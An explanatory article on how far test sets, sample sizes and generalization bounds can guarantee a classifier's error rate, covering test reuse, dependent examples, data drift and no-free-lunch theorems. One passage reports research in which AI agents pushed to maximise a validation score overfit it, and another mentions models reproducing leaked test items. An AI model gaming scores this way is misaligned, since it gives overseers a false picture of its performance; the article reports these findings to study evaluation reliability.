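# Data drift and why deployed classifiers carry no general guarantee on error or sample size

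## Error rates, samples and what a test set guarantees

A classifier is a learned rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters and programs that flag suspicious card payments or detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Developers fit the rule to past examples, count its errors on other past examples they held back, and deploy it if the count is low enough. Data drift is a difference between the held-back examples and the data the classifier receives later. It can raise the number of errors without anyone noticing, because the right answers for new cases often arrive late or not at all.

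Even without data drift, nobody could say in advance, for every problem, how often a learned classifier will err or how many examples it needs. Statistics offers narrower guarantees, each with its own conditions. The simplest comes from a test set, and explaining it introduces most of the terms needed for the others.

### The basic terms

A company's spam filter is a classifier whose inputs are emails and whose two classes are spam and legitimate. An email's label is its true class, which someone usually has to establish by reading the email. A learning algorithm receives training data, which is a list of emails with their labels, and returns a classifier. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates the same setup with papayas, where the inputs are fruits described by colour and softness, and the label is 1 if the fruit is tasty and 0 otherwise.

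The theory treats each email and its label as a random draw from a probability distribution, which specifies how likely every combination of email and class is. The training and test data come from the training distribution, here the mail that reached the company last year. The deployment distribution describes the mail that the filter will classify in use, say next month's. Nobody knows either distribution in full. Because the label is random too, the definitions also cover ambiguous cases, such as a newsletter that some employees want and others consider spam.

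The error rate of a classifier is the probability that it is wrong on a fresh case from a stated distribution. The rate depends on that distribution, so the same mail filter can have one error rate on last year's mail and another on next month's. A developer can't observe the error rate directly, but can count mistakes on a sample, which is a finite list of n labelled examples. The sample is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) if every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls the i.i.d. assumption the only unverifiable one in his theory. In his example of rain forecasting, it holds only roughly, because consecutive days are not independent, although days far apart nearly are.

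### The form of a guarantee

Most guarantees in this field have the same form: with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is within ε of a stated value after n examples. Here ε is the margin, δ is the tolerated chance that the error rate falls outside that margin, and n is the sample size. For the spam filter, the guarantee might be that, with probability at least 95%, the error rate is within 3 percentage points of 5% after 2,000 examples.

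The probability refers to the random draw of the sample. If the company repeated the exercise with many fresh samples, at most one in twenty would yield an interval that misses the true error rate. For the one sample it has, the interval either contains the true rate or does not, and the company cannot tell which from the data. Neither tolerance can be zero in general. The tolerance δ is needed because all 2,000 emails might happen to be easy ones, and ε is needed because the error rate measured on a finite sample will seldom equal the true rate exactly.

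A developer might want a guarantee about an email filter's error rate or the sample size it needs at four stages. Before collecting data, she wants to know how many examples are enough to learn a good filter, but no number is enough for every problem. After training, she wants to compute the error rate from the training data alone, without holding back examples for testing. Formulas for this exist, but for large models they tend to give upper limits far above the real error. After testing, the number of errors on emails not used to build the filter supports a guarantee that needs no assumption about the learning algorithm or the difficulty of the problem. During use, she wants the guarantee to cover next month's mail, which nobody has sampled yet.

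### The guarantee after testing

Write e for the true error rate and ê for the fraction of n test examples that the filter gets wrong. Give each test example a score of 1 if the filter errs on it and 0 if not. As long as the developer finished the filter before looking at the test emails, each score behaves like the flip of a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability e, and ê is the average of n flips. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how far such an average strays from its expected value:

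P(|ê − e| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

The proof applies Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches the value a with probability at most m/a) to exp(λ(ê − e)), for any positive number λ. This gives P(ê − e ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λε)·E[exp(λ(ê − e))], where E is the average over all possible samples. Because the examples are independent, the last factor splits into n factors, one for each example. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so each factor is at most exp(λ²/(8n²)) and their product is at most exp(λ²/(8n)). The resulting bound is smallest at λ = 4nε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument bounds deviations in the other direction, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2 in front.

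Now set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

*Testing for Overfitting* (2023) points out that any two of test set size, margin and confidence determine the third. The formula has no term for the number of parameters in the classifier, the size of the training set or the kind of input, so a neural network with billions of parameters and a handwritten list of forbidden words get the same margin from the same test set. Narrowing the margin takes more additional examples than raising the confidence. At 95% confidence, a margin of ±1 point takes 18,445 examples. Halving the margin to ±0.5 points quadruples that to 73,778, while raising the confidence to 99.9% at ±1 point only about doubles it, to 38,005.

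Suppose the filter misclassifies 100 of 2,000 held-out emails. The measured error rate is 5%, and Hoeffding's margin is √(ln 40/4,000), or 3.0 points, so with 95% confidence the true rate lies between 2% and 8%. This interval is wider than necessary because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each score lies between 0 and 1, and so must allow for the largest possible variance, 0.25. At a 5% error rate, the variance is 0.0475, about a fifth of that.

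The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the fact that the number of errors in n independent trials follows a binomial distribution. For 100 errors in 2,000 trials, the 95% interval contains every error rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of 100 or fewer errors and at least a 2.5% chance of 100 or more. It runs from about 4.1% to 6.0%. In Langford's example at 90% confidence, 38 errors in 100 trials give an interval of 26% to 50% by the square-root formula and 30% to 47% by exact calculation. When each prediction is simply right or wrong, *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends always using the exact result, since no other upper bound is more precise.

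So with 2,000 examples, the exact interval is already roughly ±1 point, a margin for which Hoeffding's formula requires 18,445. But a developer can commit to Hoeffding's margin before the test, whatever the error rate turns out to be, while the width of the exact interval depends on how many errors she finds.

Often only the upper limit matters, and then ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2/δ) in Hoeffding's formula. The exact calculation is simple when the classifier makes no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−np). Setting exp(−np) equal to 5% gives p = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n trials without an error, the error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. If a filter sorts 300 test emails without a mistake, its error rate is below 1% at that confidence, whereas Hoeffding's one-sided formula gives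 a limit of 7.1%. To support a claim of less than one error in a thousand, the filter would have to sort 3,000 emails without a mistake.

### When the class that matters is rare

An overall error rate can rest on thousands of examples while the figure people care about rests on only a few. Suppose 1% of the company's mail is phishing, and the company wants to know what share of it gets through. A test set of 2,000 emails then holds about 20 phishing messages. If the filter misses two of them, the measured miss rate is 10%, and the exact 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. If it misses none, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. A low overall error rate does not rule out a high miss rate, because a filter that let every message through would be wrong on only 1% of the mail.

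Arifin and Yaacob (2025) work through a medical example in *Sample size determination for machine learning in medical research*. A hypothetical classifier detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and its designers expect a sensitivity of 85%, meaning that it catches 85% of infected patients. They want to measure this within ±5 percentage points at 95% confidence, and 20% of the suspected cases are infected. Only infected patients count toward sensitivity, and the designers need 196 of them, which requires a test set of 980 patients. If only 1% of the patients were infected, the same precision would require 19,600 patients.

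### The first premise: a classifier that does not depend on the test set

The derivation requires that the classifier be fixed before the test, that the test examples be independent of one another, and that the cases it is later used on come from the same distribution as the test set.

In Langford's version of the first premise, the learner must commit to a classifier before knowing anything about the test examples. Developers rarely work this way, because they test, adjust the classifier and test again.

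A developer can test k classifiers on the same data with only a modest increase in sample size if she fixes them all in advance. She allows each interval a failure chance of δ/k, which keeps the chance of any failure at or below δ. The required sample size becomes ln(2k/δ)/(2ε²). For 1,000 filters at ±1 point, this is 52,984 examples, less than three times the number for a single filter. The guarantee covers whichever filter comes out best.

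The calculation is no longer valid once the results of one test influence the design of the next classifier. A 2015 construction by Blum and Hardt shows how this happens. In a simplified version, 501 "filters" label every email at random. Each is tested on the same 2,000 emails, and the answers of any filter that scores below half are reversed. Each filter then agrees with the test labels about 0.9 percentage points more often than chance. A majority vote of all the filters combines these accidental agreements, which lowers the measured error rate to about 35%. Hoeffding's formula, wrongly applied, would place the true error rate between 32% and 38%, but the rate on new mail is 50%.

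Using a fresh test set for every model avoids the problem but takes many examples. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total for T models as T·ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²), or about 4.1 million examples for 100 models measured to within one percentage point. Methods that need fewer examples limit what each test reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives an algorithm that can check many adaptively chosen models against one held-back set without overfitting to it. Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard that reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best, so that the necessary test set again grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

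That protection weakens when submissions can be ranked in several ways. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that if a leaderboard lets users weight several criteria as they like, the test set it needs can grow with √k, the rate for unrestricted reuse, once the number of criteria is on the order of log k. They also attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks, using thousands of submissions that only switched between two existing models. The attacker came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials on average with feedback on separate tasks, and in 49% with a single overall score.

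Ordinary practice looks much better than these worst cases. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) describes a test set of 50,000 images on which researchers have reported hundreds of results, probably after thousands of trials, and the best models still did well on newly collected images. Allouah and Duchi also cite a study that found little severe overfitting in more than a hundred machine-learning competitions. One explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them amounts to far fewer separate tests. Another is that test sets with many classes seem harder to overfit than those with two.

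Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks to measure what developers gain by choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) on the test set. In each run they trained models with 30 random settings, then picked the best by its score on a separate validation set and, separately, the best by its score on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores significantly on every benchmark. The inflation was often small compared with the variation between random splits of the data, and the ranking of models barely changed when all of them were tuned on the test set. This is reassuring but not surprising, because the 30 settings did not depend on earlier results. For 30 classifiers fixed in advance, the formula above widens the margin by only 39%.

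Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied the adaptive case with AI agents that designed models, checked them on a validation set and chose their next step from the result. In one version, the agent learned only whether each of up to 50 models beat its best so far. This allows few enough possible sequences of answers that Hoeffding's inequality still applies to all of them at once. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. In another version, the agent saw full scores, and a fresh agent then tried to rebuild its best models from a prompt of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), without access to the validation set. The rebuilt models largely matched the originals, so little of the originals' performance can have come from quirks of that set. But when agents were given access to the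 validation data and told to maximise the validation score at all costs, that score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Reusing a validation set in good faith has caused little overfitting so far, but that depends on the good faith, which Hoeffding's inequality does not guarantee.

Test examples can also end up in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models (language models before any fine-tuning) reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the models' ranking. The formulas in this section don't apply to such a model's score, because its test set is partly a training set.

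### The second premise: independent examples

Spam arrives in campaigns of near-identical messages. If 2,000 test emails come from 200 campaigns of ten messages each, the filter will tend to get all ten messages in a campaign right or all ten wrong, so the test set contains closer to 200 independent examples than 2,000. Hoeffding's margin is 9.6 percentage points at n = 200, compared with 3.0 at n = 2,000.

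Evaluations of language models have the same problem, and the same mathematics applies because a graded answer is also a score of 0 or 1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of an evaluation as a sample from a much larger imaginary pool and estimates the model's average score over that pool. The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. For n independent right-or-wrong answers with average score s, it is √(s(1 − s)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, Miller adds a term to the squared standard error. To compute it, multiply the two scores' deviations from the average for every ordered pair of different questions in the same group, sum the products over all groups, and divide by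 n². The sum is near zero if answers within a group are unrelated, and each group counts as a single observation if its answers always agree.

Miller computed both versions of the error for Anthropic models on DROP and RACE-H, which test reading comprehension, and on MGSM, which poses the same school mathematics problems in several languages. Dividing a test's number of questions by the square of the ratio between the two errors gives the number of independent questions that would provide the same precision.

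| Evaluation | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ naive error | Worth in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size is about a third as large. Question counts alone can't predict this difference, and the size of the correction from question count to effective sample size depends on the model as well as the test.

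Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many newer evaluations are too small for it. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. When a model answers every question correctly, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%, even if the test had just 20 questions. Langford made the same objection about classifiers twenty years earlier, and the rule of three can be used instead when a test shows no errors.

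For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an approximation that stays accurate in small samples, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from a spread of plausible accuracies and updates it with the data. They find the exact binomial interval too wide, but whether it is depends on the purpose. Their coverage figures are averages over many possible true accuracies, whereas the exact interval has at least its stated coverage at every true accuracy, as a guarantee in the sense of this section must. For grouped questions in small samples, they found that Miller's correction also falls short and that only a Bayesian model of the groups reached the right coverage throughout. That method had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same model it assumes. With thousands of questions, the methods mostly agree.

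Dependence also undermines cross-validation, a common substitute for a separate test set. The developer cuts the data into K parts, trains K times, leaving out a different part for testing each time, and averages the K results. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, stresses that the K training sets overlap, so the results are not independent and a larger K need not mean more evidence. If ten results have pairwise correlations of 0.5, their average is about as informative as the average of 1.8 independent results.

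### The third premise: the same distribution in use

A careful developer can satisfy, or nearly satisfy, the first two premises by setting aside a final test set and using it only once, and by sampling whole campaigns and counting each as one observation. The third premise concerns emails that nobody has written yet. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues at IBM Research observe in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (2021) that performance guarantees assume the training data represent the data in production, and that this assumption often fails. Their example is a classifier that learned to recognise mobile phones before smartphones existed. Even if it was perfectly accurate then, it would perform very badly on photographs of today's phones.

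Drift breaks this premise. Suppose that next month a tenth of the company's mail is of a kind that was absent last year, and that the filter gets half of it wrong while doing as well as before on the rest. Its error rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.5%, far outside the exact interval of 4.1% to 6.0%. The interval is still correct for last year's mail, and a test set ten times as large would only have narrowed it around 5%.

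## Why no sample size is enough for every problem

No sample size is enough for every problem, where a problem is a distribution of inputs and labels. No-free-lunch theorems show that this is true even if the examples are i.i.d., the labels are unambiguous and the distribution never drifts.

The argument has four premises. The learning algorithm, or learner, has no information about the problem beyond the labelled examples. Any assignment of labels to inputs could be the true one. The sample contains fewer than half of the possible inputs. The error rate counts mistakes on all inputs, including those not in the sample.

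### The textbook theorem

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state the theorem for two classes. For any learner and any sample size smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a problem that some classifier solves without error, but on which the learner, with probability at least 1/7, returns a classifier with an error rate of at least 1/8.

The proof is easiest to follow for a sample of two emails. It uses four inputs, for example invoices, newsletters, job offers and delivery notices, and is restricted to problems in which these four are equally common and nothing else occurs. Each kind is either spam or legitimate, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible labelings. If the two training emails are a legitimate invoice and a spam newsletter, four of the 16 labelings fit them. These four differ only on job offers and delivery notices, which are missing from the sample.

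| Job offers | Delivery notices | Mistakes if the filter marks both as spam | Mistakes if it marks only job offers as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| spam | spam | 0 | 1 |
| spam | legitimate | 1 | 0 |
| legitimate | spam | 1 | 2 |
| legitimate | legitimate | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **1** | **1** |

The other two possible filters also average one mistake. Since each kind of email makes up a quarter of the mail, the average error rate is at least 25%. If both training emails are of the same kind, three kinds remain unseen, so the average error rate is at least 37.5%.

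For any sample size m, the proof uses 2m inputs and all 2²ᵐ labelings of them. For each input v missing from the sample, it pairs each labeling with the one that differs only at v. Both labelings produce the same training data, so the learner returns the same classifier for both, and that classifier is wrong at v for exactly one of them. So the error at v, averaged over all labelings, is 1/2. At least m of the 2m inputs are missing from any sample, so the average error rate is at least 1/4, and at least one labeling has an expected error rate of at least 1/4.

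The figures 1/7 and 1/8 follow from this average being at least 1/4. If the error rate is at least 1/8 with probability p, its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8, which is 1/4 or more only if p is at least 1/7. Hirata (2025) formalised the theorem in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* so that a computer can check the proof.

The error bound of 1/8 gets worse as the number of possible inputs grows. An exercise in the same textbook shows that if there are at least k times as many inputs as examples, the expected error on some problem is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). A filter with 20 yes-or-no features has 1,048,576 possible inputs. With 10,000 training emails, k is 104 and the bound is 49.5%. The sample would have to exceed 524,000 emails to cover half the possible inputs, and every additional feature doubles that figure. If the number of possible inputs is infinite, no finite sample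 is large enough for every problem.

Changing the learner does not help. A problem on which one learner fails is easy for another, such as one that ignores the data and always returns the correct labeling for that problem. But this second learner fails on other problems.

### Success on each problem and success on all of them

Three decades earlier, *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error* (Devroye, 1982) had shown that at any fixed sample size the error can be close to that of guessing. A simple construction with K equally common inputs gives the result. A coin flip fixes each input's label before anyone collects data. After n examples, the next input is unseen with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, and any prediction for an unseen input is wrong half the time. The average error rate over the coin flips is therefore at least ½(1 − 1/K)ⁿ, and some outcome of the flips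 gives an error rate at least that high. For 100 million examples and 10 billion inputs, this lower bound is 49.5%.

The bad problem depends on n here, because K must be much larger than the sample. For any one value of K, a learner that simply memorises labels will succeed in the end. With 1,000 inputs it reaches an expected error of 1% after about 3,900 examples, and with a million inputs after about 3.9 million. So two statements that sound alike have to be kept apart:

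- For every problem, there is a sample size that brings the expected error below 1%.
- There is a sample size that brings the expected error below 1% on every problem.

For some learners, every noiseless problem has a sample size large enough to bring the expected error below any chosen level above zero. In 1977 the statistician Charles Stone proved that certain simple rules approach the lowest possible error rate on every problem as the training sample grows, and on a noiseless problem that rate is zero. One of these rules labels an input by majority vote among the most similar training examples. But no learner has a single sample size that is enough for every problem. A developer needs such a sample size for planning because she doesn't know which problem she has.

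Devroye also showed that the error need not approach the lowest possible rate as fast as c/n, even if the constant c can differ between problems. A practitioner therefore can't rely on estimating c from a few small samples and extrapolating. For any learner and any sequence of positive numbers that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a problem on which the error exceeds the lowest possible rate by more than that sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) point out in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* that this bad problem stays the same for all n.

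A later version of the theorem covers every sample size. It allows, for example, a sequence of error levels that stays at 6% for the first billion examples, stays at 5% until a billion billion, and continues down to zero just as slowly. For some noiseless problem, the learner's expected error is at or above that sequence at every sample size. The proof again assigns labels by coin flips, but this time a few inputs are common and infinitely many others are rare. Even if a sample of size n contained the n most common inputs, the remaining inputs would have enough total probability to keep the expected error that high.

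Unlabelled data do not remove the difficulty, because the slow-rate theorem holds even if the developer knows exactly how often each input occurs. The uncertainty is about which label goes with each input. Devroye concluded that any result on how fast the error falls requires assumptions about the joint distribution of inputs and labels.

### Three possible rates

Such an assumption is often expressed as a class, a set of candidate classifiers that the developer believes includes a correct one. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) examines how fast the error can fall for a given class. It covers only noiseless problems, on which the class contains classifiers with error rates arbitrarily close to zero. A class is learnable at rate R(n) if some learner's expected error on every such problem is at most C·R(cn) after n examples, where the positive constants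 C and c may depend on the problem. For classes of at least three classifiers, there are exactly three possible best rates: exponential (e⁻ⁿ), linear (1/n) and arbitrarily slow.

Any finite class can be learned at an exponential rate. Suppose the developer has 1,000 candidate filters, one of them perfect, and the learner returns any filter that fits all the training data. If every imperfect filter misclassifies at least 1% of the mail, the chance that at least one of them fits all n training examples is at most 1,000 × 0.99ⁿ. This bound is 4.3% for 1,000 examples and about two in a million for 2,000.

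A class of cut-offs on a continuous score has a linear rate. Suppose an email is spam if its score is above some unknown value, and the learner marks as spam everything that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring spam in the training data. It errs on a new email only if that email is spam and scores lower than all the earlier spam. Among n + 1 emails in random order, the chance that the last one is the lowest-scoring spam is at most 1/(n + 1). No learner can improve on the linear rate for every such problem. The class of all classifiers is an example of the third kind, with arbitrarily slow rates.

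To tell which rate a class has, Bousquet and colleagues use a branching diagram called a Littlestone tree. It starts with an input, each of whose two possible labels leads to another input, and so on. Every finite path of labels must fit some classifier in the class. If the class has no infinite tree of this kind, its rate is exponential. With a continuous score the tree can be infinite, because there is always another score between the highest one labelled legitimate and the lowest one labelled spam. If the score is a whole number, such as the number of links in an email, then once an email with seven links turns out to be spam, only a few cut-offs remain possible, so that class has an exponential rate. The classes with arbitrarily slow rates are those with an infinite tree of a stricter kind, in which each step labels a group of inputs, one larger than the group before, and every combination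 of labels must remain possible.

*Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* finds the same three rates for any fixed number of classes, again without noise.

Even if the error falls quickly on every problem, there may be no single sample size that is enough for all of them. Suppose that all spam comes from one mailing service, that the k-th possible service has k addresses, and that any subset of those addresses may send spam. One spam email identifies the service and leaves only finitely many possibilities, so the error falls exponentially as the sample grows. But whatever sample size the developer chooses, the service might have a thousand times as many addresses, and the sample would then miss most of them. Antos and Lugosi made the converse point in 1998 that worst-case bounds don't show how the error falls on one fixed problem, because the worst problem may be different for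 each sample size. The classical theory, which requires one sample size for all problems, depends on a measure of a class's richness called the VC dimension, which is infinite for the mailing services.

Even when the developer knows the rate, she may not know the constants. A neural network with a million parameters, each stored as a 64-bit number, is one of at most 2⁶⁴'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ classifiers. This class is finite, so the rate is exponential if one of the networks is perfect. But if the imperfect ones err on at least 1% of cases, the calculation used for the 1,000 filters gives a probability below one only after 4.4 billion examples. The network may well learn from far fewer, but she can't work out how many just from knowing that the rate is exponential.

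### Real problems are not arbitrary

The obvious objection is to the second premise, that any assignment of labels could be the true one. The proofs assign labels by coin flip, which is not how an email comes to be spam. The theorems show that each learner fails on some problem, but not whether anyone will encounter that problem in practice.

A different no-free-lunch theorem seems to close this gap. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that if every labeling has equal weight, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen inputs. The table above shows a small case. Wolpert took this to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, so that choosing the model with the best validation score has no more formal justification than choosing the one with the worst.

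Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reject that reading. Giving every labeling equal weight amounts to assuming that the labels already seen carry no information about the rest, which makes learning impossible by definition. Wolpert's defence was that unequal weights could favour one algorithm as easily as another. They answer that this argument gives equal weight to all possible weightings, again without a reason. Their objection seems right, but it applies only to the averaged theorem. The textbook theorem needs no weights, and they accept it.

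They then argue that many standard learners take two inputs, the data and a class of classifiers, and should be judged relative to that class. Their main example is empirical risk minimization, which returns the classifier in the class with the fewest training errors. For a finite class F and n i.i.d. examples, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best classifier in F by at most √(ln|F|/(2n)), whatever the distribution. With 1,000 filters and 2,000 emails, this bound is 4.2 percentage points. A learner that returned the filter with the most training errors would approach the error rate of the worst filter in the class. This difference is a provable reason to prefer empirical risk minimization, and no-free-lunch theorems do not undermine it.

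The 4.2-point guarantee holds for a specific sample size, but it only limits how far the learned filter's expected error can exceed that of the best filter in the class. If the best filter errs on 30% of the mail, the expected error is guaranteed only to be at most 34.2%. A larger class may contain a better filter, but it also widens the 4.2-point margin. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) separates a justification relative to a model, which learning theory can provide, from an absolute justification of the model, which it cannot. The developer needs some other reason to trust the class, such as knowledge of how spammers work.

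In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give a more general reason for confidence. They argue that real problems tend to be simple and that neural networks are biased toward simplicity too. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. Fewer than one in a million strings can be shortened by 21 bits or more, so if real labels were drawn uniformly from all possible labelings, they would almost never be compressible by that much.

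To test this, they used trained networks to compress labels. When a network outputs probabilities, each label it predicts confidently can be stored as a short code, and the total size is the length of the codes plus the size of the compressed network. For most of the tabular datasets they tried, and for two standard image datasets, this total was far smaller than the labels stored directly. They also turned tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays into images, with one pixel per column, and convolutional networks, which are designed for images, still predicted well on them. Language models showed a similar bias. GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences that took longer formulas to produce, and even GPT-2 models with random, untrained parameters assigned higher probability to simpler sequences.

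This is good evidence against the idea, often inferred from the no-free-lunch theorems, that every field needs its own hand-built learner. It is weaker evidence about an arbitrary new task, since public datasets mostly come from problems where someone expected learning to work. A problem can also be simple in this sense and still be impractical to learn. A short program can label each email by the last bit of a cryptographic hash of its text, but a practical learner that predicted those labels would reveal a weakness in the hash function. Goldblum and colleagues also note that transformers, the networks behind current language models, cannot implement many simple algorithms that would generalize well.

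With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier trained on n examples whose description takes K bits has an error rate at most √((K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)) above its training error. For 1,000 bits, 20,000 examples and 95% confidence, this margin is 13.2 percentage points. But the developer learns the training error and the description length only after collecting the data and training the classifier.

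Knowing that real data have structure is not enough to determine how many examples a classifier needs. If spam is any email with more than a certain number of links, a simple learner that picks a cut-off needs 99 examples to bring its expected error down to 1%. If spam instead depends on which of 10,000 equally active addresses sent the email, with no pattern among the addresses, reaching the same error takes about 39,000 examples. Both problems are highly structured when structure is measured by compression, since even in the second, a list of 10,000 bits is enough to reproduce the labels of a million emails from their senders.

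## Error bounds computed from the training data, and why they are loose

A developer who has trained a spam filter knows its training error, the fraction of the training emails it gets wrong. A generalization bound is a formula that converts the training error into an upper limit on the error rate, using only the training data and facts about the learner. If these limits were tight, she could train on all her labelled emails instead of holding some back for testing.

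Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to the training error, because the filter depends on the emails it is scored on. A learner that memorises 2,000 training emails and marks everything else as legitimate has a training error of zero, however high its error rate on new emails. The usual remedy is to restrict the classifiers the learner may return and look for a margin that holds for all of them at once.

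### Finite classes

Let H be a finite class of classifiers, chosen before anyone collects data. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, a rule known as the union bound. Together with Hoeffding's inequality, it limits the chance that any classifier in H has a training error ε or more away from its error rate to 2|H|·exp(−2nε²), where |H| is the number of classifiers. Setting this equal to δ gives the formula for testing k filters on one test set, with |H| in place of k:

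n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

With this many examples, the margin holds no matter which classifier the learner picks or how, because |H| counts every classifier it could return.

A neural network with one million 8-bit weights has |H| = 256^1,000,000 possible versions, so ln|H| is about 5.5 million. Guaranteeing a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence then requires about 1.1 billion training examples, whereas a test set of 738 examples gives the same margin for the finished network. With 60,000 training examples, as in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, the margin is 680 percentage points.

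Such a bound is vacuous, which *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) defines as guaranteeing no better error than guessing labels at random. With ten equally common classes, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so any upper limit on error of 90% or more is vacuous.

Theorists have kept working on bounds computed from the training data, even though test sets give much tighter ones. Nagarajan (2021) argues in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* that a bound from held-out data is about as tight as a bound can be, but doesn't explain why the network does well on new cases. It relies only on the network having done well on other new cases. A bound computed from the training data alone might explain why the network generalizes.

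### VC dimension

Counting classifiers gives no bound for an infinite class, such as all cut-offs on a continuous score. But if n emails have different scores, the cut-offs can label them in only n + 1 ways, one for each possible number of emails above the cut-off. In 1971, Vapnik and Chervonenkis built a theory on this observation by counting labelings instead of classifiers.

A class of classifiers shatters a set of inputs if every possible labeling of the set comes from some classifier in the class. The class's VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. Cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1. They shatter any single email but no pair, because no cut-off marks the lower-scoring email as spam and the higher-scoring one as legitimate. Linear filters that add up 20 weighted features and compare the total with a threshold have a VC dimension of 21.

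On n ≥ d inputs, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)ᵈ labelings. For the linear filter and 2,000 emails that is about 10⁵¹, out of 10⁶⁰² conceivable ones. The proof of the bound compares the training error with the error on an imaginary second sample of the same size, so that only labelings of 2n emails matter, and then applies the union bound to those. The chance that any classifier in the class is off by more than ε is at most 4(2en/d)ᵈ·exp(−nε²/8). Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook gives the resulting sample size as

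n = C·(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

for some constant C. With a smaller constant the same expression is also a lower limit, since with fewer examples every learner fails, on some distribution, to come within ε of the best classifier in the class.

The explicit inequality is loose even for small models. For the linear filter, which has 21 adjustable numbers, it requires about 840,000 emails to give a 5-point margin at 95% confidence. For standard deep networks, the VC dimension is at least on the order of the number of weights. Nagarajan summarises the classical result as a margin of about √(p/n) for p weights and n examples. That margin is vacuous once the weights outnumber the examples, as they usually do in deep learning.

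### Networks can fit random labels

Better proofs cannot tighten bounds of this type. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors trained the same networks twice on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with random ones. The networks fitted the training data perfectly both times, but they did well on new photographs only after training on the true labels. After training on random labels, they did no better than chance.

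A bound that depends only on the model class, the sample size and the training error must give the same limit for the network trained on correct labels and the one trained on random labels. Since the network trained on random labels misclassifies about 90% of new photographs, no valid limit of this kind can be below about 90%.

A useful bound must therefore include something that differs between the two cases. Weight size was a natural candidate, since training on random labels tends to produce larger weights. Researchers proposed many bounds based on weight norms, which measure that size, but most were far too large. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) computed one for two ordinary image networks and got error limits of 314 million per cent on MNIST and about 4 × 10²¹ per cent on CIFAR-10.

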